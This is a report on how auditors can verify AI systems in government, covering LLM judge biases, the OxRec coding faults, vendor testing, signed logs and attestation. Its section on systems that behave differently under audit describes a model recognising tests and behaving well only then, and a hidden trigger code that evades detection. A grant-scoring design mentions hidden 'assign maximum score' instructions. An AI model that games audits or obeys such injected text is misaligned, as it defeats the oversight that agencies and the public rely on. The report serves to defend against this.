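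The planted errors also have to be as hard to notice as real ones. Auditors can copy them from errors that reviewers found in earlier samples, though this leaves out kinds of error that nobody has noticed. Caseworkers should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which files they involve. The agency should use the results to change workloads or screens before it blames individuals. Otherwise, staff may hunt for test files and neglect the rest of their work.

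The agency can test for selective overriding by planting the same error in files that differ only in the applicant's apparent nationality and giving the versions to different caseworkers. This takes more cases than the basic test. With 30 planted errors in each group and catch rates around 70%, the two rates would have to differ by about 23 percentage points for the agency to be reasonably sure the difference was not due to chance.

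A good catch rate answers only part of Green's objection. It shows that staff can correct a tool's mistakes, but not that the agency should use the tool. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients, for example, objected to the practice of scoring every applicant.

### Language models as checkers

An ordinary program can compare the income in a summary with the figure on a payslip. Judging whether the summary leaves out something important takes more understanding, so agencies may want a second language model to check the first. Published tests, mostly of models that are now out of date, show two problems with this.

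A model's judgment can be swayed by things that have nothing to do with quality. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had language models choose the better of two answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. The overall agreement rate looked reassuring because it did not measure the effect of order.

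The other is *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested models on news summaries. Without special training, GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. Training models to recognise their own writing better also increased their preference for it. The agency would run this risk if its checker came from the same model family as its assistant.

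Buying the checker from a different company than the assistant helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A checker that tends to make the same errors as the assistant is likely to approve them.

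The combined estimator can correct for a biased checker because the random sample measures how far the checker's results differ from human judgement. But a checker, like the automated judges of attacks, can make different errors on different systems, so an agency comparing two assistants needs a separate human-reviewed sample for each.

### AI as an audit assistant

Auditors also use language models for their own work, such as summarising interviews. Asgari and colleagues (2025), whose study the VA's inspector general cites, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences that a language model wrote to summarise medical consultations. About 1.5% of the sentences contained something the consultation did not support, and the model left out about 3.5% of what was in the transcripts. If unsupported statements occurred independently at that rate, a 40-sentence summary would have a 45% chance of containing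 at least one. Auditors who rely on such summaries need to compare every statement that supports a finding with the recording, and to read some transcripts in full to look for omissions.

The VA inspector general's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) describes tools the office uses to transcribe and summarise meetings and interviews for audits, inspections and investigations. The office tests each application on public data before authorised staff use it with VA data, and a subcommittee monitors the risks. The strategy requires testing and monitoring tailored to each use, but gives no error rates. Testing on public data is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it may not show how well a tool handles an interview full of medical abbreviations.

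By September 2026 the office was also using Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations from its inspections, as Graham (2026) reports in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*. Three months earlier, the office had criticised the clinical use of Copilot Chat and one other tool. A mistake in an inspection summary does not directly change a patient's treatment, but an inspected hospital could fairly ask the office, as the office asked VA, who evaluates the output and whether anyone can trace which text the AI wrote.

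Switzerland's audit office has published a more detailed plan. *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026) describes AI agents that run tools auditors already use, such as programs that extract accounting entries or look for unusual ones. The auditors decide which tools an agent may use, starting with one, such as a search of a document store, and adding others as they gain experience. The agent can then run several tools in sequence, with a log of each step, and the auditor judges the results. The paper refers to "early experiments" at the office but reports no error rates.

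One of their illustrations shows why the log is not enough. An agent starts with 15,420 accounting entries, identifies 127 as anomalies and passes 23 high-risk ones to the auditor. As with the applications that the fraud model did not flag, the auditor learns nothing about the 15,293 entries that the agent did not flag. If only one in 200 were suspicious, the agent would have missed 76 entries, more than three times the number it passed on. A complete log would show that the agent ran the right tools in the right order, but it would not reveal the 76 missed entries. The auditor still has to draw a random sample from the entries that the agent left out.

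Audit offices may soon face this problem on a larger scale. *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce* (Willig and Schreyer, 2026) cites an estimate by the four largest accounting firms that AI agents will contribute 20% to 30% of a typical financial audit by 2029. The firms have a commercial interest in the technology, and public audit offices have different mandates, so the forecast is a poor guide to what those offices will do. Willig and Schreyer also argue that an audit office needs to use agents itself to audit other agencies' agents credibly. Using them probably does help, but an office that depends on a product can also become less willing to criticise it.

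A model can also help auditors study decisions that people made. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Public Evaluation*, Fonner (2025) proposes training a model on a programme's past decisions, then testing it for fairness and accuracy to examine the officials who made them. Fonner tried this on a COVID-relief grant programme. The research centre that published the work belongs to IBM, which sells AI. The approach can highlight patterns in thousands of files, but a gap in the model's output might come from the training rather than the officials, so auditors would have to confirm it in the original decisions before reporting it.

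The Netherlands Court of Audit has published an audit based largely on AI analysis. Dutch organisations that use more than 50,000 kWh of electricity or 25,000 cubic metres of gas a year must take every energy-saving measure that pays for itself within five years. The government also subsidises energy savings, so it may be paying for measures that the law already requires. The court reported on this overlap in early 2026, and Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues (2026) write in *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit* that they "relied heavily on AI" to map it.

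An audit will overstate waste if the AI wrongly matches a subsidised measure to a legal obligation, and understate it if the AI misses a match. Suppose an AI system classified 10,000 subsidised measures and found that 30% overlapped with an obligation. Auditors could classify a random sample of 400 by hand, without seeing the AI's answers. If they found that the AI had wrongly reported 36 overlaps and missed 16, it would have overcounted by 20, or 5% of the sample. The corrected estimate would be 25%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. The audit office could publish this estimate with its interval and keep the 400 manual classifications so others can check its work.

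## Checking that the system in use is the one that was tested

A test result describes one version of a system with one set of settings. It loses its value if officials use a different version or different settings, whether because a vendor cheated, somebody installed an update or a programmer made a mistake. The Dutch probation service commissioned a test of its tool for predicting reoffending before introducing it in 2018, but its computers then ran a different calculation from the one tested for about seven years.

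### OxRec's programming faults

The probation service writes reports advising prosecutors and courts on suspects and offenders. For each report, staff fill in OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, which uses 13 characteristics such as age, sex and drug misuse to estimate the chance that a person will reoffend within one or two years. It gives one estimate for any offence and another for violent offences, and puts each in a category. For any offence, a chance below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium and above 50% is high. Staff used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and 97 published court judgments mention its results.

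The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate examined the tool in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). Its staff read the source code and design documents, compared them with the formulas that the developers had published, and checked the version history to see when each fault began. They found three, all present since 2018:

| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| The program swapped the formulas for people who had been detained and people who had not | Estimates were too low for the first group and too high for the second |
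| It treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained | None, because the swap cancelled it out |
| For any offence, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 | Estimates were too low for people who misused drugs |

The Dutch version also left out two original inputs. One was migration background, which the service removed because using it would have discriminated directly by ethnicity. The program gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the prisoners in the original data had one. The other omitted input was severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The program scores everyone as if they had no such illness, so it underestimates the risk for people who have one. Such shortcuts can work for estimating a population's average risk, but the Inspectorate found that they cause errors for individuals. The developers could have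 avoided these errors by retraining the model without the two inputs, which would have adjusted the other weights.

The weights come from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held at some point between 2001 and 2009. Before the launch, the developers tested the model on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012 and found that it greatly overestimated their risk of reoffending. They scaled all the predictions down by the same factor but kept the Swedish weights. The model was also worse at ranking Dutch people by risk. When one person who reoffends and one who does not are picked at random, it gives the first a higher score 68% of the time, compared with 75% in Sweden. This may be partly because 11 of the 13 inputs are defined differently in the Dutch version. For example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month in Sweden, but Dutch staff also count volunteering and looking after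 children.

The Dutch test was useful evidence about the developers' calculation, but not about the program the probation service later built. Staff would have struggled to notice the difference because they could not see the weights and the swapped formulas still produced believable percentages. A training podcast also told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. The software showed them OxRec's result just before asking for their final assessment, and the two matched in 78% of cases.

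### How many assessments were wrong

To measure the effect, the Inspectorate created a file with every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. It calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's program did it, and compared the categories:

| Category from the faulty version | Any offence | Violent offence |
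|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The category was therefore wrong in about 21% of combinations for any offence and 6% for violent offences. The percentage behind the category was never exactly right. For any offence, it was too low in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and too high in the rest, by an average of 6.2 points.

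These are shares of input combinations rather than people, so each combination counts once, whether it describes thousands of offenders or none. A yes-or-no input such as severe mental illness is "yes" in half of all combinations, which is surely far more often than among real offenders. Multiplying 21% by 43,500 assessments gives about 9,000 wrong categories a year, but the true number could be much lower or higher. Part of the 21% also comes from leaving out two inputs, not from the programming faults. A category counts as wrong here if it differs from the one the intended formula would give, and that formula itself often misjudges who will reoffend.

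The press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), gives a higher figure for how often the tool misjudged the risk, "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The full report contains no such calculation. The share of combinations with at least one wrong category must lie between 21% and 27%, so it could be a quarter, but that would be a quarter of combinations, not of recommendations. When a member of parliament asked about the quarter, the state secretary replied with the 21% and 6%, as recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026). Some press reports give 20%, which is presumably the 21% rounded down.

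The state secretary also said that nobody can now establish whether the faults changed the probation service's advice, because the advice rested on human judgement. That is fair, but the service could probably still count the real assessments that had a wrong category. It could run a corrected program on the answers in the data it has collected since 2018, which the Inspectorate thought the service could have used to retrain the model. This would replace the 21% with a count of people, although it would miss the effect of severe mental illness, which staff had no way to enter.

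### The pause and the repair

The Inspectorate warned the probation service in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026. The government explained in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) that the service needed time to prepare new working arrangements. During the pause, staff assess the risk without OxRec, and a colleague may check their work.

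The service wants to use the tool again once it has verified the whole program and made the other improvements. In March 2026 the state secretary expected to report progress to parliament in the autumn.

The repair could have introduced a new error. While the formulas were swapped, people detained for less than six months got the right formula by accident. Once the service corrected the swap, they would get the wrong one unless it also corrected the second fault. The ministry mentions "some" changes to the software but specifies only the correction of the swap. The Inspectorate recommends checking the program again after every change.

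### Recomputing known cases by hand

A calculator would have been enough to find the swapped formulas. OxRec is a Cox regression, a type of model that adds up the weights for a person's answers to get a score and then turns the score into a risk. In its usual form:

risk = 1 − S^(e^score)

S is the share of people with a score of zero who do not reoffend. Suppose S is 0.70 for people who were not detained and 0.62 for people who were. An offender misuses drugs, and the weights for all the other answers add up to −0.1. The score should be −0.1 + 0.571 = 0.471, but the faulty program would make it −0.1 + 0.512 = 0.412. (All these numbers except the two drug weights are invented.)

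| Offender | Calculated by hand | Shown by the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Not detained | 1 − 0.70^(e^0.471) = 43.5%, medium | 1 − 0.62^(e^0.412) = 51.4%, high |
| Detained for a year | 1 − 0.62^(e^0.471) = 53.5%, high | 1 − 0.70^(e^0.412) = 41.6%, medium |

Either case alone would have exposed the problem. The calculation involves no randomness, so any mismatch larger than a rounding error proves that the program does not follow the formula.

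A match proves much less, because someone who had been detained for four months and did not misuse drugs would have received the right result even with all three faults present. The first two cancelled out and the third did not apply. The auditor therefore needs a basic case, plus one for each alternative answer, under both formulas. For OxRec that is a few dozen cases. They should include boundary cases, such as a detention of exactly six months. Whoever calculates the expected results should work from the published formula without looking at the code, to avoid copying its mistakes. The agency can keep the cases and rerun them automatically after every change.

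This check also has to cover required functions that are missing from the software. The Inspectorate found no programming faults in three other tools that the probation service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. But the manuals require a combined score when staff use more than one of these tools, and the software did not calculate it.

Recomputing cases cannot show whether the formula is good. A perfectly programmed OxRec would still use Swedish weights. It would also use a neighbourhood score and income, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. An agency may use such inputs only under strict conditions, including proof that they make the tool substantially better. The probation service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the result by only 0% to 2% on average, but such a small effect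 makes it hard to argue that the tool needs the score.

### When a vendor owns the system

The probation service had OxRec's formula and its own source code. An agency that buys a system may have neither, but it can still query the system, have the vendor run test data or rely on the vendor's statements.

#### Querying the system

If the formula is secret, the auditor can't calculate the correct answers by hand, but can compare the live system with the version that the agency tested. Suppose the benefits agency bought its payslip reader and kept 300 random payslips from the acceptance test, along with the incomes that the reader entered. The agency now submits the same payslips to the live service. If all 300 results are the same, the auditor can be 95% confident that the live version would read fewer than 1% of such payslips differently. If any result has changed, the vendor should explain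 why, even if the new result is better.

A language model's answers to the same case can vary even when the system has not changed, so the agency has to submit each case several times, both at the acceptance test and later, and compare how often each answer occurs.

#### Supplying test data

If the vendor runs the test, the agency should ask for the output for each test case and calculate the metric itself. It should also withhold the correct answers so that the vendor cannot adjust the outputs to match them. The vendor could still test a better version than the one it sells. To check this, the agency can resubmit a random sample of the cases through its ordinary account and compare the outputs.

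#### Relying on the vendor's statements

Vendors' statements often contain too little to check. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed copies of the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet and interviewed 19 people from vendors and agencies. More than 300 public bodies use the FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions, when buying AI.

Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results. Eighteen of those mentioned a metric without giving a number. Others gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". On training data, 22 forms received the lowest score, meaning they had little or no relevant information. Vendors were better at explaining what their product was for, and 16 forms got the top score on that.

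The interviews suggest why. Vendors expected competitors to obtain the forms through public records laws, and many saw the forms as a chance to advertise. Some vendors could not have answered fully anyway, because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it.

The sample was only 39 forms, and the researchers scored how much vendors disclosed without checking whether it was true. The lack of checking makes the finding worse for agencies, because even a form with top marks could contain false figures. The GovAI Coalition's own review mainly checks that a form is complete. Kuehnert and colleagues advise agencies to treat the FactSheet as the start of a conversation and to add independent audits, pilots or tests. An agency could start by asking which version of the system the figures describe and whether that is the version the vendor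 is offering.

#### What a contract can secure

An agency has the most power to demand access before it signs. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, OMB's memorandum on buying AI (M-25-22) directs agencies to include contract terms that let them regularly monitor and evaluate a system. It also encourages them to require contractors to monitor their own systems. For auditors, the most useful terms would require the vendor to:

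- let the auditor query the live system through an ordinary account
- record the version, input and output for every decision
- announce changes in advance and keep the old version available for comparison
- show the code and parameters to an auditor who is bound to secrecy, at least after a serious failure

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four US agencies and found that none of the four systematically collected lessons from such purchases, so they were missing chances to share good contract terms on data rights and testing. All four agreed to change their policies. A commentator in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) asked the more basic question of how an agency can audit AI tools without an explicit audit policy.

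#### Is black-box access enough?

When an auditor tests a system from outside, the vendor does not have to reveal trade secrets, the auditor needs less specialist knowledge, and the test covers the whole system that applicants face, including the software around the model. An auditor who studied only the model's parameters could miss a fault in the program that crops the payslips. Black-box tests can also be thorough for a simple system with a published formula, and a few dozen queries would have exposed OxRec's faults.

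But those queries would not have shown that the faults dated from 2018, which the Inspectorate learned from the version history. They would also have been much less informative if the formula had been secret, because someone who does not know the correct percentage has no reason to find 51.4% more suspicious than 43.5%. Black-box tests can show that a system does badly on the cases tested. To verify a claim that it does well everywhere, or that it has always worked this way, the auditor also needs to see the code and the records. An agency that has to prove its claim should not benefit from a contract that kept the evidence from the auditor.

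### Systems that behave differently under audit

An auditor's queries may also be handled differently from ordinary ones. This is often unintentional. The vendor may have updated the test copy before the live one, or the agency may have set different thresholds for flagging applicants in the two. But a vendor can do it deliberately, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only then. In principle, a machine-learning model could learn to behave differently on tests if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly on inputs that looked like tests.

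Audits are often easy to recognise because the applicants have invented names, hundreds of requests arrive within an hour, and pairs of applications differ only in postcode.

Suppose a system treats 10% of applicants unlawfully but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which it does with probability r. The chance that a single test case reveals the problem is:

0.10 × (1 − r)

If the system never recognises tests, 29 cases give the auditor a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. If it recognises 99% of them, the chance per case falls to 0.1% and the auditor needs 2,995 cases. If it recognises all of them, it gives exactly the same answers throughout the audit as a system without the problem, so the auditor cannot tell the two apart from their answers, however many queries the auditor sends.

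A fault can also stay hidden in a system that does not detect when it is being tested. Suppose somebody has set up the fraud model never to flag an application with a certain eight-character code in its reference field. With 36 letters and digits, there are 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, possible codes, so an auditor who tried a million at random would have a chance of about one in 2.8 million of finding the right one. An auditor who read the source code would find the rule if a programmer had written it in plainly, but a rule the model learned in training might be spread over millions of parameters, and even white-box access might not reveal it.

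Auditors can make their tests harder to recognise by running them from ordinary accounts, with realistic files, during normal office hours. But fictitious applications waste officials' time and may be unlawful, and the auditor never knows how convincing they are.

A better method is for the auditor to draw a random sample of decisions that the system has already made about real applicants, and have people check them. Because the sample is drawn afterwards, the auditor's choice of cases could not have affected how the system handled them. Suppose the payslip reader misread 2% of 400 payslips in an announced test and 6% of 400 from live use. The difference is 4 percentage points, give or take 2.7, so it is probably not due to chance.

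The live payslips might have been harder to read. To find out, the auditor can submit the 24 misread payslips again. If the software now reads most of them correctly, either it has changed or it handles the auditor's requests differently. Sampling past decisions would miss the eight-character code if only a few people used it. Sampling also depends on an unaltered record of those decisions.

### Version hashes and signed logs

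A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. The formula SHA3-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a number of 256 binary digits. Changing a single character gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. An agency can use hashes to link its decisions to its tests:

1. At the test, the auditor hashes the model, the program around it, the settings and any written instructions to the model, and records the results.
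2. In live use, the software writes a log entry for every decision, with these hashes, the input, the output and the time.
3. Each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it: hash₂ = H(entry₂ + hash₁), hash₃ = H(entry₃ + hash₂), and so on. Anyone who deletes or changes an old entry makes all the later hashes wrong.
4. The agency signs the latest hash with a secret digital key and deposits it with an outside body, such as the audit office, every day.

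With the outside copy, the auditor can prove that the log has not changed since the deposit. An agency that held the only copy could rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. The hashes also show that the file the auditor tested is the one named in the log.

The auditor still has to trust the software that writes the log. A dishonest or badly written program could run one model and record the hash of another. Hashing also covers only the files someone chose to include, so a change to an omitted settings file would go unnoticed. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the agency may receive only a version name, which the vendor can reuse for a different model.

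Hashes and logs take little computing time or storage. An ordinary computer can hash a file of several gigabytes in under a minute, and a year of OxRec assessments would fit on a phone. Most agencies should start with hashes and logs before considering anything more elaborate. But a hash can't show whether a program works properly. If the probation service had logged one with each assessment, the auditor could have confirmed that the program stayed the same from day to day, but could not have detected its faults from the hashes.

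### Remote attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area whose contents even the computer's operating system and the company that runs the data centre cannot read or change. The processor can also hash what it has loaded there and sign the result with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. In *remote attestation*, someone elsewhere checks this signature, so they don't have to rely on the agency's own software to report what is running.

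Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designed such a system for agencies that use a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring rules secret, so that applicants do not write for the machine, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency followed its declared procedure. The design works as follows:

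1. When a proposal arrives, software hashes the original file and removes hidden text, where an applicant might have put an instruction such as "assign maximum score". It records anything suspicious and hashes the cleaned text.
2. The protected area starts up. The processor hashes the model, scoring rules, instructions and supporting software, and signs the result together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
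3. An outside verifier compares the result with a list of approved hashes, which the agency signed and published when it adopted the procedure.
4. Inside the protected area, the model scores the cleaned proposal.
5. Before anything leaves, the protected area signs a bundle that contains the score and explanation, the time, and the hashes of the proposal, the model and the output.
6. The agency adds the bundle to a log in which any later change is detectable. A human panel makes the funding decision and records where it disagrees with the model.

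An appeal board can then verify, without seeing the model, that the approved model and rules produced this score from this proposal and that nobody changed the score afterwards. If the auditor earlier tested a model with the same hash, the test results apply to the model that scored the proposal.

The board still has to trust the processor's manufacturer, its protected keys, the firmware, the verification service and whoever keeps the list of approved hashes. Bicakci notes a conflict of interest if the agency itself keeps the list, and would prefer an independent body. The cleaning in step 1 takes place outside the protected area, so an auditor should repeat it on some of the original files.

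A valid bundle also does not show that it is the only one. Because a language model's scores vary, an agency could run a proposal ten times and log only the score it preferred. To prevent this, the protected area could number its runs, and the auditor could look for missing numbers. The auditor should also check that every decision has a bundle, since officials might have used another system for some of them.

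Intel and AMD already sell suitable processors, and Microsoft offers a cloud service that runs language models in this way. Protected areas slow the model down and take time to start, but Bicakci gives no measurements of the delay and advises agencies to measure it on their own workload. An agency with a few thousand proposals a year can probably tolerate delay more easily than one that answers the public in real time.

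Attestation cannot show that the scoring rules are sensible. If they favour a certain style of writing, the bundle proves only that the agency applied the same bias to everyone. Attestation also does not help if the auditor tested the approved model on the wrong proposals, for instance only on those written by experienced applicants.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A vendor could use one to prove that its secret model achieved a certain score on an auditor's test, without showing the model and without secure hardware. This would take four steps:

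1. The vendor publishes a *commitment*, a hash of the model's parameters mixed with a secret random number. It can no longer switch to another model without the auditor noticing.
2. The auditor sends the test cases and the right answers.
3. The vendor runs the model and produces a proof of three things: the parameters match the commitment, the outputs come from running those parameters on the test cases, and the stated score follows from the outputs and the right answers.
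4. The auditor checks the proof with a small program, without seeing the parameters.

The check can be much quicker than repeating the calculation. Many proof systems turn the calculation into a polynomial, a sum of powers of x, and test it at a random value of x. Two different polynomials whose highest power is d can agree at no more than d values. If the highest power is one million and the auditor's program chooses from 10^18 values, the chance that a false calculation passes is at most:

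1,000,000 ÷ 10^18 = one in a trillion

The vendor adds random numbers to the calculation so that the values the auditor sees reveal nothing about the parameters.

The auditor has to trust the mathematics, the software that creates and checks the proofs and, in some systems, the people who generated the initial secret numbers. A proof covers only the run it describes, so to show that the agency uses the same model every day, the vendor would have to attach a proof with the same commitment to every decision.

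Bicakci describes the computation needed to create a proof as prohibitive for large language models with tens of billions of parameters, and regards the method as a medium-to-long-term option. The amount of computation depends on the size and design of the model and the length of the text. A small fraud model would need far fewer calculations, so it is a more realistic place to start. OxRec would be easier still, but its formula is public, so anyone can check it with a calculator.

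A vendor can give a valid proof of a claim that is worthless. In the benefits example, a model that flagged nobody would be 96.6% accurate, and the vendor could prove that figure without revealing that the model never flags anyone. The vendor could also prove an excellent score on clean scans when most applicants send blurred photographs.

A vendor that sees the test cases before it commits to a model can train the model on them. If it can commit to 100 models and publish only the best result, some of that result will be due to luck. The auditor should choose the metric and the cases, reveal the cases only after the vendor has committed to a model, and count every attempt.

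## What auditors found when they asked agencies for proof

An agency can write a careful metric record, file it and never look at it again. To find out whether the benefits agency really uses its precision metric, an auditor could ask for the results of the past few months and what staff did about them. A convincing answer might look like this:

| Month of flags | Date of calculation | Precision | What the agency did |
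|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 May | 30% | No action needed |
| February | 29 May | 27% | No action needed |
| March | 29 June | 23% | On 20 July the head of investigations explained that a new form no longer asked about second jobs |
| April | 29 July | 22% | Staff stopped using the flags on 3 August |

The four results are dated just after the 90-day wait for investigations. If they were all dated the week before the audit, the agency would probably have created them for the audit. The auditor can check the dates against a record that is hard to alter, such as the email that carried each result.

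The *named owner* is the head of investigations. The auditor can ask them, without warning, what the last figure was and what happens if the next one is too low. The *changed decision* on 3 August is the best evidence, because the auditor can check the case files to see whether investigators stopped working from the flags that week. Several hundred case files are much harder to fake than a manager's written explanation for a bad month.

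The record of failures also counts in the agency's favour. If the model's true precision were 27%, with 1,000 flags a month, chance alone would push the measured figure below 25% about one month in fourteen. The agency would have only a 7% chance of going three years without a failure. If it reported results of around 27% and no failures in three years, the auditor should ask whether it had left out bad months. A clean record would be normal for a model with a true precision of 30%, because its measured figure would almost never fall below 25%.

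Policies, inventories and completed forms are weaker evidence, because an agency can produce all of them without anyone having looked at a result. A policy describes what the agency intends, an inventory lists the systems it knows about, and a form records what someone wrote on one day. Auditors can still use the inventory to pick systems and the forms to find claims to test. Most of the American findings from 2026 concern such documents, and several agencies could not produce even those.

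### The April 2026 deadline

Under M-25-21, federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum risk practices for their high-impact AI. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had the most complete paperwork. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, or 810 entries. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, which exempted them from the requirements. An auditor would still have to compare the entries with test results and monitoring data. The entries cover only the uses VA had classified as high-impact, which did not include the chat tools its clinicians use.

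NASA's spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact AI use had the proper guardrails, but NASA wrote in its updated inventory that it was still developing the monitoring protocols and that nobody had completed the independent review. An auditor should give more weight to the inventory, because an agency has little reason to invent gaps in its own compliance. The State Department had met some of the requirements for two high-impact uses but gave no information about how people could appeal.

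The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. An auditor would ask which uses and when, because staff switching off a system after it fails a test is good evidence that the test had consequences. Labor's updated inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had not posted updated inventories and did not respond to FedScoop. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The department had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. The five departments may have kept their documents internal, so the public cannot tell whether they missed the deadline.

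Waivers were rare. FedScoop describes one at the Department of Energy, where the chief AI officer waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department lists the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

Waivers may be scarce because agencies comply with the seven practices, or because agencies decide that their systems are not high-impact. That decision exempts an agency from the practices and lets it avoid the paperwork and publicity of a waiver.

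### The incentive to call a system low-risk

Two agencies avoided the deadline for some AI systems by reclassifying them as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified an AI records management system, and its one remaining deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The Department of Energy reclassified Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which were the department's only two deployed high-impact uses in that inventory.

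Both agencies may have been right. An assistant that helps laboratory staff write emails is not normally a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights or safety. But clinicians at VA use a similar Microsoft product to summarise patients' care. The classification depends on what people do with the tool, so an auditor cannot check it from the product's name. At Oak Ridge, the auditor could read a random sample of Copilot requests to see whether any concerned safety inspections or hiring.

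The trouble is that the office that classifies a system often has to do the extra work if it chooses "high-impact". Suppose full compliance takes 400 hours of staff time and a central office reviews one in ten low-risk classifications. If the only consequence of a wrong classification is having to do the 400 hours later, then:

expected cost of a wrong low-risk classification = 0.10 × 400 = 40 hours

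expected cost of a correct high-impact classification = 400 hours

More frequent reviews narrow the difference but cannot remove it. Even if the central office reviewed nine classifications in ten, an agency office could expect the wrong classification to take 360 hours. An office that misclassifies a system has to lose something more, such as permission to use the system until it complies.

This matters even when officials are honest. Terms such as "principal basis" and "significant effect" leave room for judgement, and an official with no spare staff will tend to decide doubtful cases in the way that means less work. Publicity adds to the incentive. NASA exposed its gaps by listing them, whereas the General Services Administration published an inventory without risk levels, so readers could not use it to find high-impact systems with missing practices.

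Calling every system high-impact would also be a poor solution. At 400 hours each, 82 systems would need 32,800 hours, or a year's work for about 19 people, and some of that time would go to transcription tools instead of fraud models. A low share of high-impact uses is therefore weak evidence by itself. FedScoop found that Treasury had labelled one of 16 IRS uses involving information technology as high-impact. That could well be correct, since many such tools only help staff write code or manage computers.

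One remedy is for someone outside the responsible office to check the decision. The IRS's AI governance policy provides for a review when an official decides that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, and the reviewer can overrule the official. This safeguard is sensible, but it applies only if someone has recognised that the use belongs on the presumed list.

An auditor can check a random sample to estimate how many high-impact uses an agency missed. Suppose an agency lists 200 uses and labels 20 of them high-impact. The auditor draws 45 of the other 180 at random, finds out how staff use them, and concludes that six meet the definition. That is 13%, which suggests the agency missed about 24 high-impact uses, more than the 20 it identified. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 9 to 48, but even 9 missed uses would justify a review of the whole list.

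### Inventories that rely on self-reporting

Auditors who sample from an inventory cannot find systems that nobody entered in it. In May 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Agriculture (USDA) published *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, an inspection of the department's AI. USDA had listed 82 operational uses in its 2024 inventory. It compiled the list by asking the people responsible for each use to report it once a year, and the inspectors could not verify that the list was complete or accurate.

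The same inspection found that USDA had met the requirement to publish an inventory every year. Both findings are correct, since a department can publish a list on time without knowing what is missing from it. USDA had also appointed a chief AI officer and published a strategy and a compliance plan. It had not updated its policies, written a policy for generative AI or put in place the minimum practices for high-impact uses.

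Self-reporting works worst for *shadow AI*, the AI tools that employees use without approval. An employee who pastes case notes into an unapproved chatbot is unlikely to mention it in an annual survey.

GAO examined the IRS's internal inventory more closely and found quality problems in 62 of the 126 entries as of June 2025. Nearly 10% lacked basic facts, such as whether the system was active or what stage it had reached. Some entries were also added very late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system that looks for possible insider threats among its computer users but did not add it to the inventory until June 2025.

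Other systems were missing altogether. The IRS had left out the AI, some of it biometric, that its contractor ID.me uses to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials told GAO they had not known ID.me used AI. The criminal investigation unit had not listed several contracted tools that gather online information to build criminal cases. Its officials found OMB's 2024 instructions on commercial tools unclear and worried about revealing methods to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven uses under the clearer 2025 instructions.

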